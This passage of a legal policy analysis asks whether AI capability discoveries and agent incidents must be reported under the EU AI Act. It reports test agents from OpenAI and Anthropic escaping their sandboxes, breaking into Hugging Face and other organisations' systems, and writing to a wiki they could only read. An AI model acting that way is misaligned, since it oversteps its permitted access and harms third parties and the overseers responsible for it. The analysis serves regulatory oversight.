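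To update the document, the company also has to carry out the full risk assessment required by Measure 1.2. This means identifying and analysing the risks again, deciding whether they are acceptable and adding safeguards if they are not. The company can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. For new evaluations, the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The company must then "confirm" the update, which means obtaining the approvals its own procedures require. The fixed deadline starts only after that, and gives the company five business days to provide the AI Office with access.

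Suppose a company needs two weeks to reproduce a researcher's finding, four weeks for evaluations, one week to write up the results and one week for approval. If it then takes all five business days allowed for sending the update, the AI Office receives it nine weeks after the company first heard of the danger. If someone had used the model to permanently disable a substation, the first incident report would have been due within two days. If the researcher was an independent evaluator who published after the usual six weeks, the Office could read about the capability online three weeks before it received the update.

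There are good reasons to allow more time for a Model Report than for a first incident report. A Model Report contains far more, including evaluation results, samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and a new justification, and rushed evaluations could easily be wrong. Also, if the company determines while writing the report that the risks are no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

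But if the AI Office knew about the finding during those nine weeks, it could act on it, such as by warning grid operators or checking whether other companies' models have the same ability. The Code does let a signatory take up to 15 extra business days to provide a full Model Report or update if it sends a short interim one without delay and the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. However, this option is meant to help companies place models on the market, so it does not naturally apply to a discovery about a model already on the market. The drafters could have required a similar early notice for dangerous discoveries but did not.

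What counts as reasonable presumably depends on the danger. Six months would be hard to defend for a finding that a model can help novices make a pathogen. The AI Office could clarify this in guidance. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting asked the Office for ongoing guidance on how to comply in light of new developments.

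If a discovery does not materially undermine the justification, the AI Office may not learn of it until the next periodic update. Signatories provide these updates at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip one if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or if its capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" since the last report.

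The last exception brings back the problem with hidden abilities, because a company could say that the ability had been there all along. This problem probably won't matter much for models that companies keep improving. But models that are no longer among a company's most capable need no periodic updates, even though people may find new uses for them for years.

The AI Office may therefore never hear about a finding that fell within a company's safety margin, or about a foiled attack from which the company thought it had learned nothing new. It also has no regular figures on how often near misses occur, although near-miss reporting is one of the features of other safety-critical industries that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers for AI. A company that has not signed the Code has not committed to producing a Model Report, so the AI Office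 cannot count on an update from it.

The Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, but Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that this access is only a first step. Companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. Deciding that a finding is not "material" enough for an update is the same kind of judgment.

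The position is somewhat better for signatories than this suggests. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can provide evidence to the AI Office on request. A decision not to update the Model Report after a credible warning about attacks on power grids should count as one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which shows that it is willing to ask.

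## How was the threshold applied to the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing acted on other organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents led to the first publicly known reports under Article 55. OpenAI reported two of them to the AI Office and sent no formal report on a third. Anthropic briefed the Commission, but it is not publicly known whether the company filed a serious incident report.

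None of these events is known to have injured anyone, so it was not obvious that they met the definition in Article 3(49). But in each case the models had already reached somebody else's systems, so the events were more than capability discoveries.

| Incident | Systems affected | What the Commission is known to have received | Closest outcome in Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, and an application on the cloud platform Modal | A report from OpenAI | Harm to property, or a data protection infringement |
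| German wiki, from May 2026 | DSEwiki, a site for programmers | A report from OpenAI, date undisclosed | Harm to property, but only weakly |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | A public registry of software | No formal report | None shown |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed 30 July 2026 | Three organisations | A briefing from Anthropic | Depends on what the models reached |

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company did not intend to release, but agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

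The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. An agent also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal. Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, but the company found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

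Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its models were responsible and said so publicly the next day. On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* by the Reuters journalist Foo. If so, OpenAI was well within the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, which would have ended on 25 July.

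The five-day reporting period arguably started earlier. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent had internet access it was not supposed to have. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after agents took down an internal service. If the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was already a serious breach, a report was due by 10 July, before most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the people who handled the July incident did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. The Code does not specify whose awareness starts the period in a large company.

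It is less clear which of the four outcomes in Article 3(49) the intrusion led to. Even if a platform like Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, nobody has reported an irreversible disruption. Harm to property is arguable, because Hugging Face had to deal with compromised servers and stolen credentials. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary harm as limited, and it is unclear whether a compromised server is damaged property. If the private data included personal data, somebody may have infringed data protection law. The theft alone would not establish this, however, and the Commission would want to see interference with rights on a large scale.

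The case fits much better under the cybersecurity category that the Code and the Commission add to the Act's list. The models' involvement led to a break-in at another company. The models also broke into their own developer's infrastructure, so the case may qualify even on the narrower reading, which requires the breach to affect the provider.

Bastians and Herbosch argue that this case was reportable but that future ones may not be. They seem right that it was reportable for a signatory such as OpenAI, though this is easier to defend under the Code and the Commission's guidance than under Article 3(49) alone. A future case could differ if, for example, there were no breach. If the same models had found the same unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software but stayed inside the test environment, OpenAI would have learned nearly as much about the models' capabilities but would have had no breach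 to report.

Harm thresholds cause similar doubts in the United States. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". They conclude that the Hugging Face case arguably fell outside all four.

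### The German wiki and RubyGems

DSEwiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents began using it to exchange messages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They were only allowed to read the site, but they left about 18,000 messages, many of them answers to test questions.

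Outside researchers revealed this on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it the next day and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had behaved in ways OpenAI did not intend. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "We have indeed received an incident report" (AFP, in Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*, 2026).

Regnier would not say when OpenAI sent the report, and its legal basis is also undisclosed, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. He said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

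Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contradicts this by stating that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Regnier's statement is better evidence because he made it on the record and several news agencies carried it. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not report the incident before the researchers published their findings, but the article does not say so.

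It is hard to match the episode to any of the listed outcomes. The agents stole nothing, and The Next Web notes that nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. Deleting thousands of unwanted posts is a nuisance, but the main test in the Commission's draft guidance is whether property has become unusable, and a wiki that someone can clean up probably has not. The agents did get round the site's restrictions, which could count as a cybersecurity breach, but hardly a serious one on the known facts.

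The classification matters because OpenAI may have reported late. According to The Next Web, Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before they disclosed it. Suppose they learned of it on 10 August and filed the report on 5 September. The Code's 15-day deadline would have passed on 25 August if the agents had caused serious harm to property, but if the agents had caused none of the listed harms, there was no deadline and the report was voluntary. The Commission would therefore have to prove that the incident was serious before it could penalise the delay.

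Outsiders also brought the RubyGems incident to light. In September, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download code, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempt. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report.

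Euractiv may be right to suggest that OpenAI is interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, but that would not explain why the company reported the wiki, which also caused no obvious harm. The disputed facts are a simpler explanation. On OpenAI's account, its agents did nothing at RubyGems that needed reporting. The researchers say the agents attempted an attack, but a failed attempt would be at most a near miss. A successful one could conceivably have led to a listed harm, because a compromised registry can spread malicious code to many other programs.

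So OpenAI may have been right not to report the RubyGems incident, and the Commission has not publicly said otherwise. But companies are poorly placed to judge such cases if they learn about them from outsiders months later. In both incidents, the AI Office depended on a provider that either had not noticed what its agents were doing or had not disclosed it.

### Anthropic's briefing

Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Commission official whom Foo quotes said that both providers "will also report to us more information", which suggests that the first contact was fairly brief.

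Article 55 does not require reports to take a particular form, so a briefing could satisfy the duty to report if it contained the relevant information. As a signatory, Anthropic has also committed to the more detailed list of information in Measure 9.2. It may have filed a full report later, but there is no public record that it classified the intrusions as serious incidents, and the Commission has not said it should have.

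The same outcomes might apply as for Hugging Face, depending on what the models accessed or damaged. If the access was substantial, the cybersecurity category would again be the natural one. It would be odd if OpenAI had to report one such intrusion and Anthropic did not have to report three, although the extent of the damage could justify treating them differently.

### Did the Act apply to models under test?

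The lawyers who commented on these cases disagreed more about the status of the models than about the harm. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they are placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting duty because Article 2(8) exempted the test and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market.

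The Commission would have to overcome both objections. Breaking into another company is arguably not "testing", so the exemption may have ended when the agents escaped, but the end of an exemption does not by itself make a model subject to Article 55. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, also points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

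In October, an anonymous Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Customers in the EU were among those affected. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

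The comparison makes sense as policy, but it is weak as an interpretation of the text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use, and OpenAI did not supply the escaped agents to anyone. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, was probably right when he told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

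The exception for real-world testing doesn't help much either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. This describes a planned trial, whereas OpenAI had meant to keep its agents away from the internet.

The Commission gave a better answer when it told MLex (2026) that it would assess each incident individually, and that internal use of a model, including testing of this kind, might count as placing it on the market. This fits its existing view that a model used only inside a company can be on the market if its use affects the rights of people in the Union. That condition could be met if the agents took personal data belonging to Hugging Face's European users. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep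 in-house are outside the Act.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called case-by-case assessment "not enough for legal certainty". His complaint is fair, because a company deciding within five days whether it must report needs to know if its model is covered, and hearing that it "might" be is little help. The uncertainty also weakens the case for a fine.

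The Commission's simplest argument relies on GPT-5.6 Sol. Arnold and Llerena contrast it with the "unreleased" research model, which implies that OpenAI had already released it. Article 2(8) covers only testing before a model reaches the market, so it would not exempt further tests of a released model, even with its safeguards reduced. But GPT-5.6 Sol played the smaller part, so the Commission might have to show that this model's contribution alone led to a reportable outcome. It would not have to if the research model came from the same pre-training run, because the Commission would then treat the two as one model. OpenAI describes them as comparable in scale but does not say whether they share a run.

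Article 55(1)(c) could also be read more broadly, though a court would probably want some link between the incident and a model that makes the company a provider. The article requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents and does not expressly limit this to incidents involving models they have released. OpenAI was already a provider of other models, so perhaps it had to report an incident involving this one too. But recital 115 refers to an incident caused by "the model", and the rest of Article 55 concerns the models that make a company a provider.

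Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Such a gap would be bad, but the legislators may not have avoided it, since they wrote the model rules around products that companies sell. Scannell may well be right that they "never envisaged" escapes during testing.

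This dispute has less effect on capability discoveries than on escapes. If a provider discovers a dangerous ability in a model that is already on the market, the exemption in Article 2(8) does not apply, and the harm requirement is the only major obstacle to treating the discovery as a serious incident. If the provider finds the ability in an unreleased model during a sealed test, both the exemption and the harm requirement are obstacles. The Commission's theories about escapes and people's rights do not help in that case, because the test has affected nobody.

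### What the Commission asked

All the incidents with known dates took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty to report. A provider that should have reported in July and still had not by September would be in a worse position, because its failure would have continued after that date.

The Commission sent its formal requests of 24 August to more than 30 companies, according to MLex. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the companies and left out some developers with which it had recently been in close dialogue. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included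 whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

The Commission's language sharpened in September. At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A few days earlier, Scannell had told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power was to impose fines. Article 93 supports Regnier, although it might be hard to stop Europeans from using a model that is still available elsewhere online.

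Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent them information requests. The requests concerned the intrusions into Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered.

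Uuk records that in November the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The AI Office evidently did not think the reports it had received gave a complete count, since it asked for the number of incidents. Experts on the Act's Scientific Panel had already warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents might be going unreported.

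As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have decided whether either company broke the Act. It has not published a view on which of these events were serious incidents, or on whether OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems event.

### From these filings to a harmless finding

In the wiki report, OpenAI described an event that had done no measurable harm, and the Commission accepted the report. One could treat this as a precedent and infer that the threshold may be lower in practice than Article 3(49) suggests.

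But a company can have good reasons to file a report it does not owe. By early September, OpenAI was facing questions from journalists and regulators on several continents, and the AI Office had just gained the power to fine it. An unnecessary report does a company little harm, while failing to file a required one could lead to a fine. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so OpenAI did not concede anything about the law by filing one, and neither did the Commission by receiving it. Regnier called the document an "incident report", but a spokesman's choice of words at a press briefing does not bind anyone.

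Likewise, the missing report on RubyGems is little proof that the incident fell below the threshold. The Commission might have said nothing because it agreed with OpenAI, because it was still gathering facts, or because it had more urgent things to pursue.

The wiki incident would be a poor precedent for a capability discovery even if OpenAI had been obliged to report it. The agents altered a real website that belonged to someone else, whereas a researcher who shows in a laboratory that a model could take over a wiki has not affected anyone's site. The official's remark about the testing phase supports a similar distinction, since the Commission would act once an escaped model affects the EU market.

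The closest thing to a capability discovery in these cases came in late May, when OpenAI's staff saw that an agent had reached the internet when it should not have been able to. They apparently did not know of any harm to outsiders, and OpenAI connected its models to the break-in at Hugging Face only about eight weeks later. An early report to the AI Office might have prompted some useful questions, but Article 3(49) did not require one given what OpenAI knew then. A wider duty probably would not have produced one either, because the staff who saw the agent's behaviour did not convey its significance to the people who handled the July security incident.

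The Commission's November questions are more informative than any of the filings. Besides incidents, the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which is a property of the models that need not have harmed anyone.

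## Which capability discoveries would be reportable?

A provider has to report a capability discovery as a serious incident only if the discovery reveals, or helped cause, one of the outcomes listed in Article 3(49). The six cases below, three real and three invented, test this rule. Unless a case suggests otherwise, we assume that the model is on the EU market and counts as a model with systemic risk, and that its provider has signed the Code of Practice.

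### Help with a biological weapon

Suppose outside evaluators recruit forty people with no training in biology and ask each to write a protocol for growing a dangerous virus. Half are allowed to use a recently released model. Virologists grade the protocols without knowing who wrote them, and the group with the model does far better. The provider had told the AI Office that its model gave beginners no material help. Nobody tries any of the protocols in a laboratory.

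The provider does not have to report this as a serious incident. The sessions may count as "unexpected system behaviour", so there is arguably an incident, but it has led to nothing beyond worrying test results. The provider would have to reassess the model's risks and almost certainly update its Model Report. It might also have to restrict access to the model.

Point (a) refers to "the death of a person", so it does not cover a discovery that only raises the risk of deaths, even if the expected loss is large. If the model adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, the expected loss is 100 lives, far more than in most incidents that providers must report. That is still a good reason to act quickly on the finding.

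The answer could change if the evaluators then tested the protocols in a laboratory, even with a harmless organism in place of the virus. If a participant was hospitalized after inhaling a toxic chemical because the model left out a safety step, the provider would have 15 days to report it, since a hospital stay can count as serious harm to health. The report would be about the missing safety step, which a more capable model might have included.

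### Factoring RSA-896

RSA is a widely used encryption method that is secure because it is hard to split a very large number into its two prime factors. Anyone who can factor the number in a public key can work out the matching private key. RSA-896 is one of the numbers that RSA Laboratories published as factoring challenges.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) records that Weis used Claude to factor the 270-digit number of that name on 19 September 2026, and gives its two factors. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing software to run on GPUs, the chips that also train AI models. It did not find a new way of factoring. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that Weis works at Anthropic and that the GPUs would otherwise have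 been idle.

This is the easiest of the six cases. Claude did what Weis asked, so nothing malfunctioned, and it is hard to see a successful research project as an incident. RSA-896 protected nobody's data, so factoring it could not compromise anyone. Weis does not say which version of Claude he used, but the conclusion would be the same for any version.

Ordinary RSA keys today have at least 2,048 bits, and Ivezic thinks conventional computers still cannot break them. Older 1,024-bit keys are a more realistic worry. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor such keys and to forge signatures made with them. These findings are not serious incidents either, because an attack that nobody has carried out has not harmed anyone.

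Suppose a researcher uses a released model to recover a 1,024-bit private key that a company still relies on, and tells only the company. The company has lost a secret, but its data and equipment are intact, so none of the outcomes in Article 3(49) has occurred. Recovering the key could count as a cybersecurity breach under the Code, but probably not a serious one, since the researcher calculated it from public information and never entered the company's systems. If a criminal used the same key to sign a fake software update that wrecked the company's machines, the model's provider would probably have to report serious harm to property.

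### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or piece of software comes from its claimed source. Its designers had entered it in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST for schemes that would withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a much faster way to attack it.

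Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice if they could find it efficiently, but did not know whether this was possible. Mythos found such a symmetry, which reduced the expected number of operations needed to break the small HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

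Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers then withdrew the scheme. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, considers the withdrawal a sign that the evaluation process works. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users whose messages an attacker could forge. The designers lost their place in the competition, but that is not harm to property in any ordinary sense.

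It is harder to decide whether Mythos Preview was on the EU market. In April, Anthropic gave it to a small group of mainly US companies instead of releasing it publicly, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. That month, a Commission spokesman said that under the Code, Anthropic had to assess risks from a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe, as Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026) reports. The AI Office still had no access in May, but its director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament that its own analysis had found "significant capabilities" (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*), so the Office did not need an incident report to learn that the model had them.

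A limited release can still place a model on the market. The Act covers any supply for use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, so giving one European company access would probably be enough. Anthropic shares Mythos through Project Glasswing. On 1 June 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join the programme. By mid-July, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were participating, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

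The later model Mythos 5 also suggests that Mythos Preview was probably on the EU market when Anthropic published the attack, though perhaps not when Mythos Preview found it. Mythos 5 evidently had European users, because Euronews reported that Anthropic had to cut them off when the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using the model in June. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an update to Mythos Preview, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the Commission would treat the two as one model if they came from the same pre-training run. Whether or not Mythos Preview was on the EU market, Anthropic did not have a serious incident to report, because the attack had led to none of the listed outcomes.

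The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a public database of AI news, classifies the finding similarly. Its entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) is labelled a "hazard" and not an "incident" because it describes no actual harm. An AI wrote this label, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. But the label follows the OECD's own distinction between incidents, which have caused actual harm, and hazards, which could cause it. The European Commission's draft guidance cites this distinction. The Act has no equivalent reporting category for hazards involving general-purpose models.

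In its July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with an immediate real-world effect. A harder case than HAWK came within five months, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was not a reportable serious incident either, because the models were unreleased and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. The statement does not mention the AI Office.

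The companies add that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A lock that relies on the broken cryptography was therefore just as weak before the model revealed the defect. This answers one argument for reporting such findings. One could argue that the discovery itself seriously harmed property, because it left every such lock unfit for its purpose and so unusable. An attacker who learned of the defect could certainly do damage, however.

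### Findings that expose an infringement

A discovery can also reveal harm that is already happening. The best documented example involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it usually posted the results as public replies.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European non-profit, describes a sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated on X between 25 December and 1 January. About 10,600 showed people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of these people were women. Around 400 of the images showed people who appeared to be under 18, though not necessarily in minimal attire. Simple requests were enough, so users did not have to trick Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images that Grok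 generated on X at 23,000 or more.

Suppose an xAI tester had discovered on 20 December that Grok would digitally undress a stranger in a photo on request. The discovery itself would not have been a serious incident, but it should have led the company to find one. Anyone at xAI who checked Grok's public replies would have seen within minutes that users were already doing this to real people. If xAI had checked that day, its first report would have been due 15 days later, on 4 January.

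The images very probably involved infringements that point (c) covers. A manipulated picture of an identifiable woman is personal data about her, and the Union's data protection law exists partly to protect a fundamental right. The law's exception for purely personal activities does not cover publishing the picture on X. With thousands of victims, the case would meet even the Commission's requirement of large-scale interference. Some victims may also have suffered serious psychological harm, which would fall under point (a).

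The requirement of an "incident or malfunctioning" is harder to apply than it looks. AI Forensics argues that Grok "worked as intended", since users did not need to bypass any safeguards. Grok posted an apology that blamed a failure of its safeguards, but a chatbot's apology is poor evidence of how it works. If the image feature did what xAI wanted, it did not malfunction, and it is hard to find the "unplanned deviation" that the Commission uses to identify an incident. A company that designed its product to break the law would then have less to report than one whose product did so by accident. A court would surely avoid that result by giving "incident" its everyday meaning, which covers a wave of abusive images.

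It is less clear whether Article 55 applied to xAI's model at the time. If a separate image model produced the pictures, it may have been too small to count as a model with systemic risk. If the model came from a training run whose products were on the market before 2 August 2025, xAI has until August 2027 to comply with the Act. However, xAI had signed the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, and AI Forensics points out that signatories agree to consider risks from sexual images made without consent.

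Regulators mostly relied on laws other than the AI Act to respond to Grok's sexual deepfakes. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. Six days later, the Commission extended an order requiring X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It then opened a procedure under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, this was its third procedure against X. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom investigated X, and the Information Commissioner looked into the misuse of personal data, according to the OECD monitor's entry *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation* (2026).

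These authorities could see what had happened without a serious incident report because the images were public. If xAI filed a report about Grok, it has not been made public. AI Forensics notes that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own website and apps, where users were making far more explicit material. In a report, xAI could still have told the AI Office how much of this material there was and which safeguards had failed or were missing.

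A model that reveals personal data raises a further difficulty, because the test itself may cause an infringement. For example, a tester might find that an odd prompt makes a released model recite passages from its training data, including a stranger's medical history. The model has then disclosed that history to at least one person who had no right to see it. This could be enough to require a report under the wording of point (c), but on the Commission's reading, a single disclosure to a tester would be far too small.

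The provider should then search its logs for the same prompt. If hundreds of users have already received strangers' medical details, the provider has a much stronger reason to report, and the reporting period starts when it finds this out. If the tester had used only invented records, planted in the training data for the test, and the logs showed no other cases, nobody's rights would have been infringed and the provider would have nothing to report.

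### When an attacker makes the discovery

A provider may learn about a capability from the police rather than from a researcher. Suppose a criminal gang uses a released model to break into a hospital's network and disable its patient monitors. A patient's heart stops, no alarm sounds, and the patient dies. The police find the gang's conversations with the model on a laptop and contact the provider, whose tests had suggested that the model could not carry out such an attack.

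The provider must report this within 10 days of becoming aware of the model's involvement, because a person has died. The reportable incident is the death, not the capability, but the final report must explain the root cause, so much of it will be about the capability. The AI Office would learn from that explanation that the provider's tests had missed something important.

The provider might question whether its model caused the death. If the gang used the model only to translate its ransom demand, the monitors would have failed without it. If the model found the way into the network, the link is clear, even though the gang decided how to use it. It would be a weak objection that the gang could have used a competitor's model, because then no provider would have to report an attack that two models could have assisted.

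A better objection is that the attack was not reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would take it outside the Commission's draft test of causation. A provider that did not know its model could attack a hospital might say it could not have foreseen this misuse. Accepting that argument would be perverse, because providers that knew less about their models would have fewer incidents to report and might even be better off testing less.

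The objection should fail, mainly because what is reasonably foreseeable does not depend only on what one company knew. Signatories must assess the risk of cyberattacks for every model the Code covers. A provider can therefore foresee that criminals will try to use its model for attacks, even if it is surprised by how well they succeed. In any case, the Code's deadlines do not depend on foreseeability.

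The attack on the hospital might also cause none of the outcomes in Article 3(49), for example if a nurse notices the blank screens, the staff check on every patient by hand, and technicians restore the network by morning. A signatory would still have to report it within five days if the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches covers attacks that a model helps to carry out, as its wording suggests.

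### When someone misuses a published finding

Suppose a researcher publishes a paper on 11 January 2027 showing that a sequence of prompts gets a released model to plan attacks on electrical substations. Nobody has tried this on a real substation, so the provider has no serious incident to report, but it must consider the finding in its risk assessment. On 3 May, attackers follow the paper's method and permanently disable a substation that will take years to replace. On 6 May, the provider learns that the attackers used its model.

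The serious incident is the May attack. It began when the attackers started using the model, which may have been some days before 3 May, and it became serious when the substation was lost. The provider's first report is due by 8 May, two days after it learned that the model was involved. What the provider read in January does not make that report late, because there was no disruption to be aware of at that time.

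If the attackers would not have thought of the prompts themselves, the paper reporting the January discovery was one of the causes of the outage in the everyday sense. But Article 3(49) covers what an incident or malfunctioning of the system leads to, and publishing a paper is a person's act, not an incident of the model. The provider should therefore mention the paper when it describes the chain of events, but not treat it as a separate serious incident.

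If the attackers had worked out the prompts themselves, without knowing of the paper, the discovery would not have caused any of the harm. It would still belong in the report, like any earlier warning, because it shows that the provider had almost four months to block the prompts.

The hardest case is one in which the attackers never use the model. Suppose the model wrote working attack code during the researcher's test, the researcher printed the code in the paper, and the attackers copied it. The code would not have existed without the test, so the discovery is part of the causal chain, and "indirectly" is broad enough to cover what followed.

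This could retroactively make the test a serious incident, with a start date several months before anyone was harmed. The provider would have two good arguments against that. First, the test was a planned experiment in which the model did what the researcher asked, so there was arguably no incident or malfunctioning. Second, the researcher's decision to publish working code contributed more to the outage than anything the model did. A careful signatory should report anyway, because the Code's deadlines apply when the model's "involvement" has led to the disruption, and writing the published code is a form of involvement.

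The HAWK attack could have raised this problem, since Anthropic published demonstration code with its paper. If a company had been protecting industrial equipment with HAWK-256, and someone had used that code to forge a command that destroyed the equipment, Mythos Preview's discovery of the attack would have been one of the causes. But the model found the flaw before anyone used the scheme.

### How the cases compare

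The danger of a capability does not determine whether the provider must report it. The most alarming ability in these cases is helping a beginner grow a dangerous virus, and its discovery is not reportable. Many ordinary programs can edit photographs, but Grok edited photographs of thousands of real people. The confidence ratings in the table are judgments about how likely a court would be to agree, since no court has yet ruled on such a case.

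| Case | Event | Causal link | Listed outcome | Serious incident report? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Help with a biological weapon | Test sessions, arguably an incident | None, as no harm followed | None | No | High |
| 2. RSA-896 | Successful research project | None | None | No | Very high |
| 3. HAWK | Successful research project; model probably on the EU market | None | None, as nobody had deployed HAWK | No | Very high |
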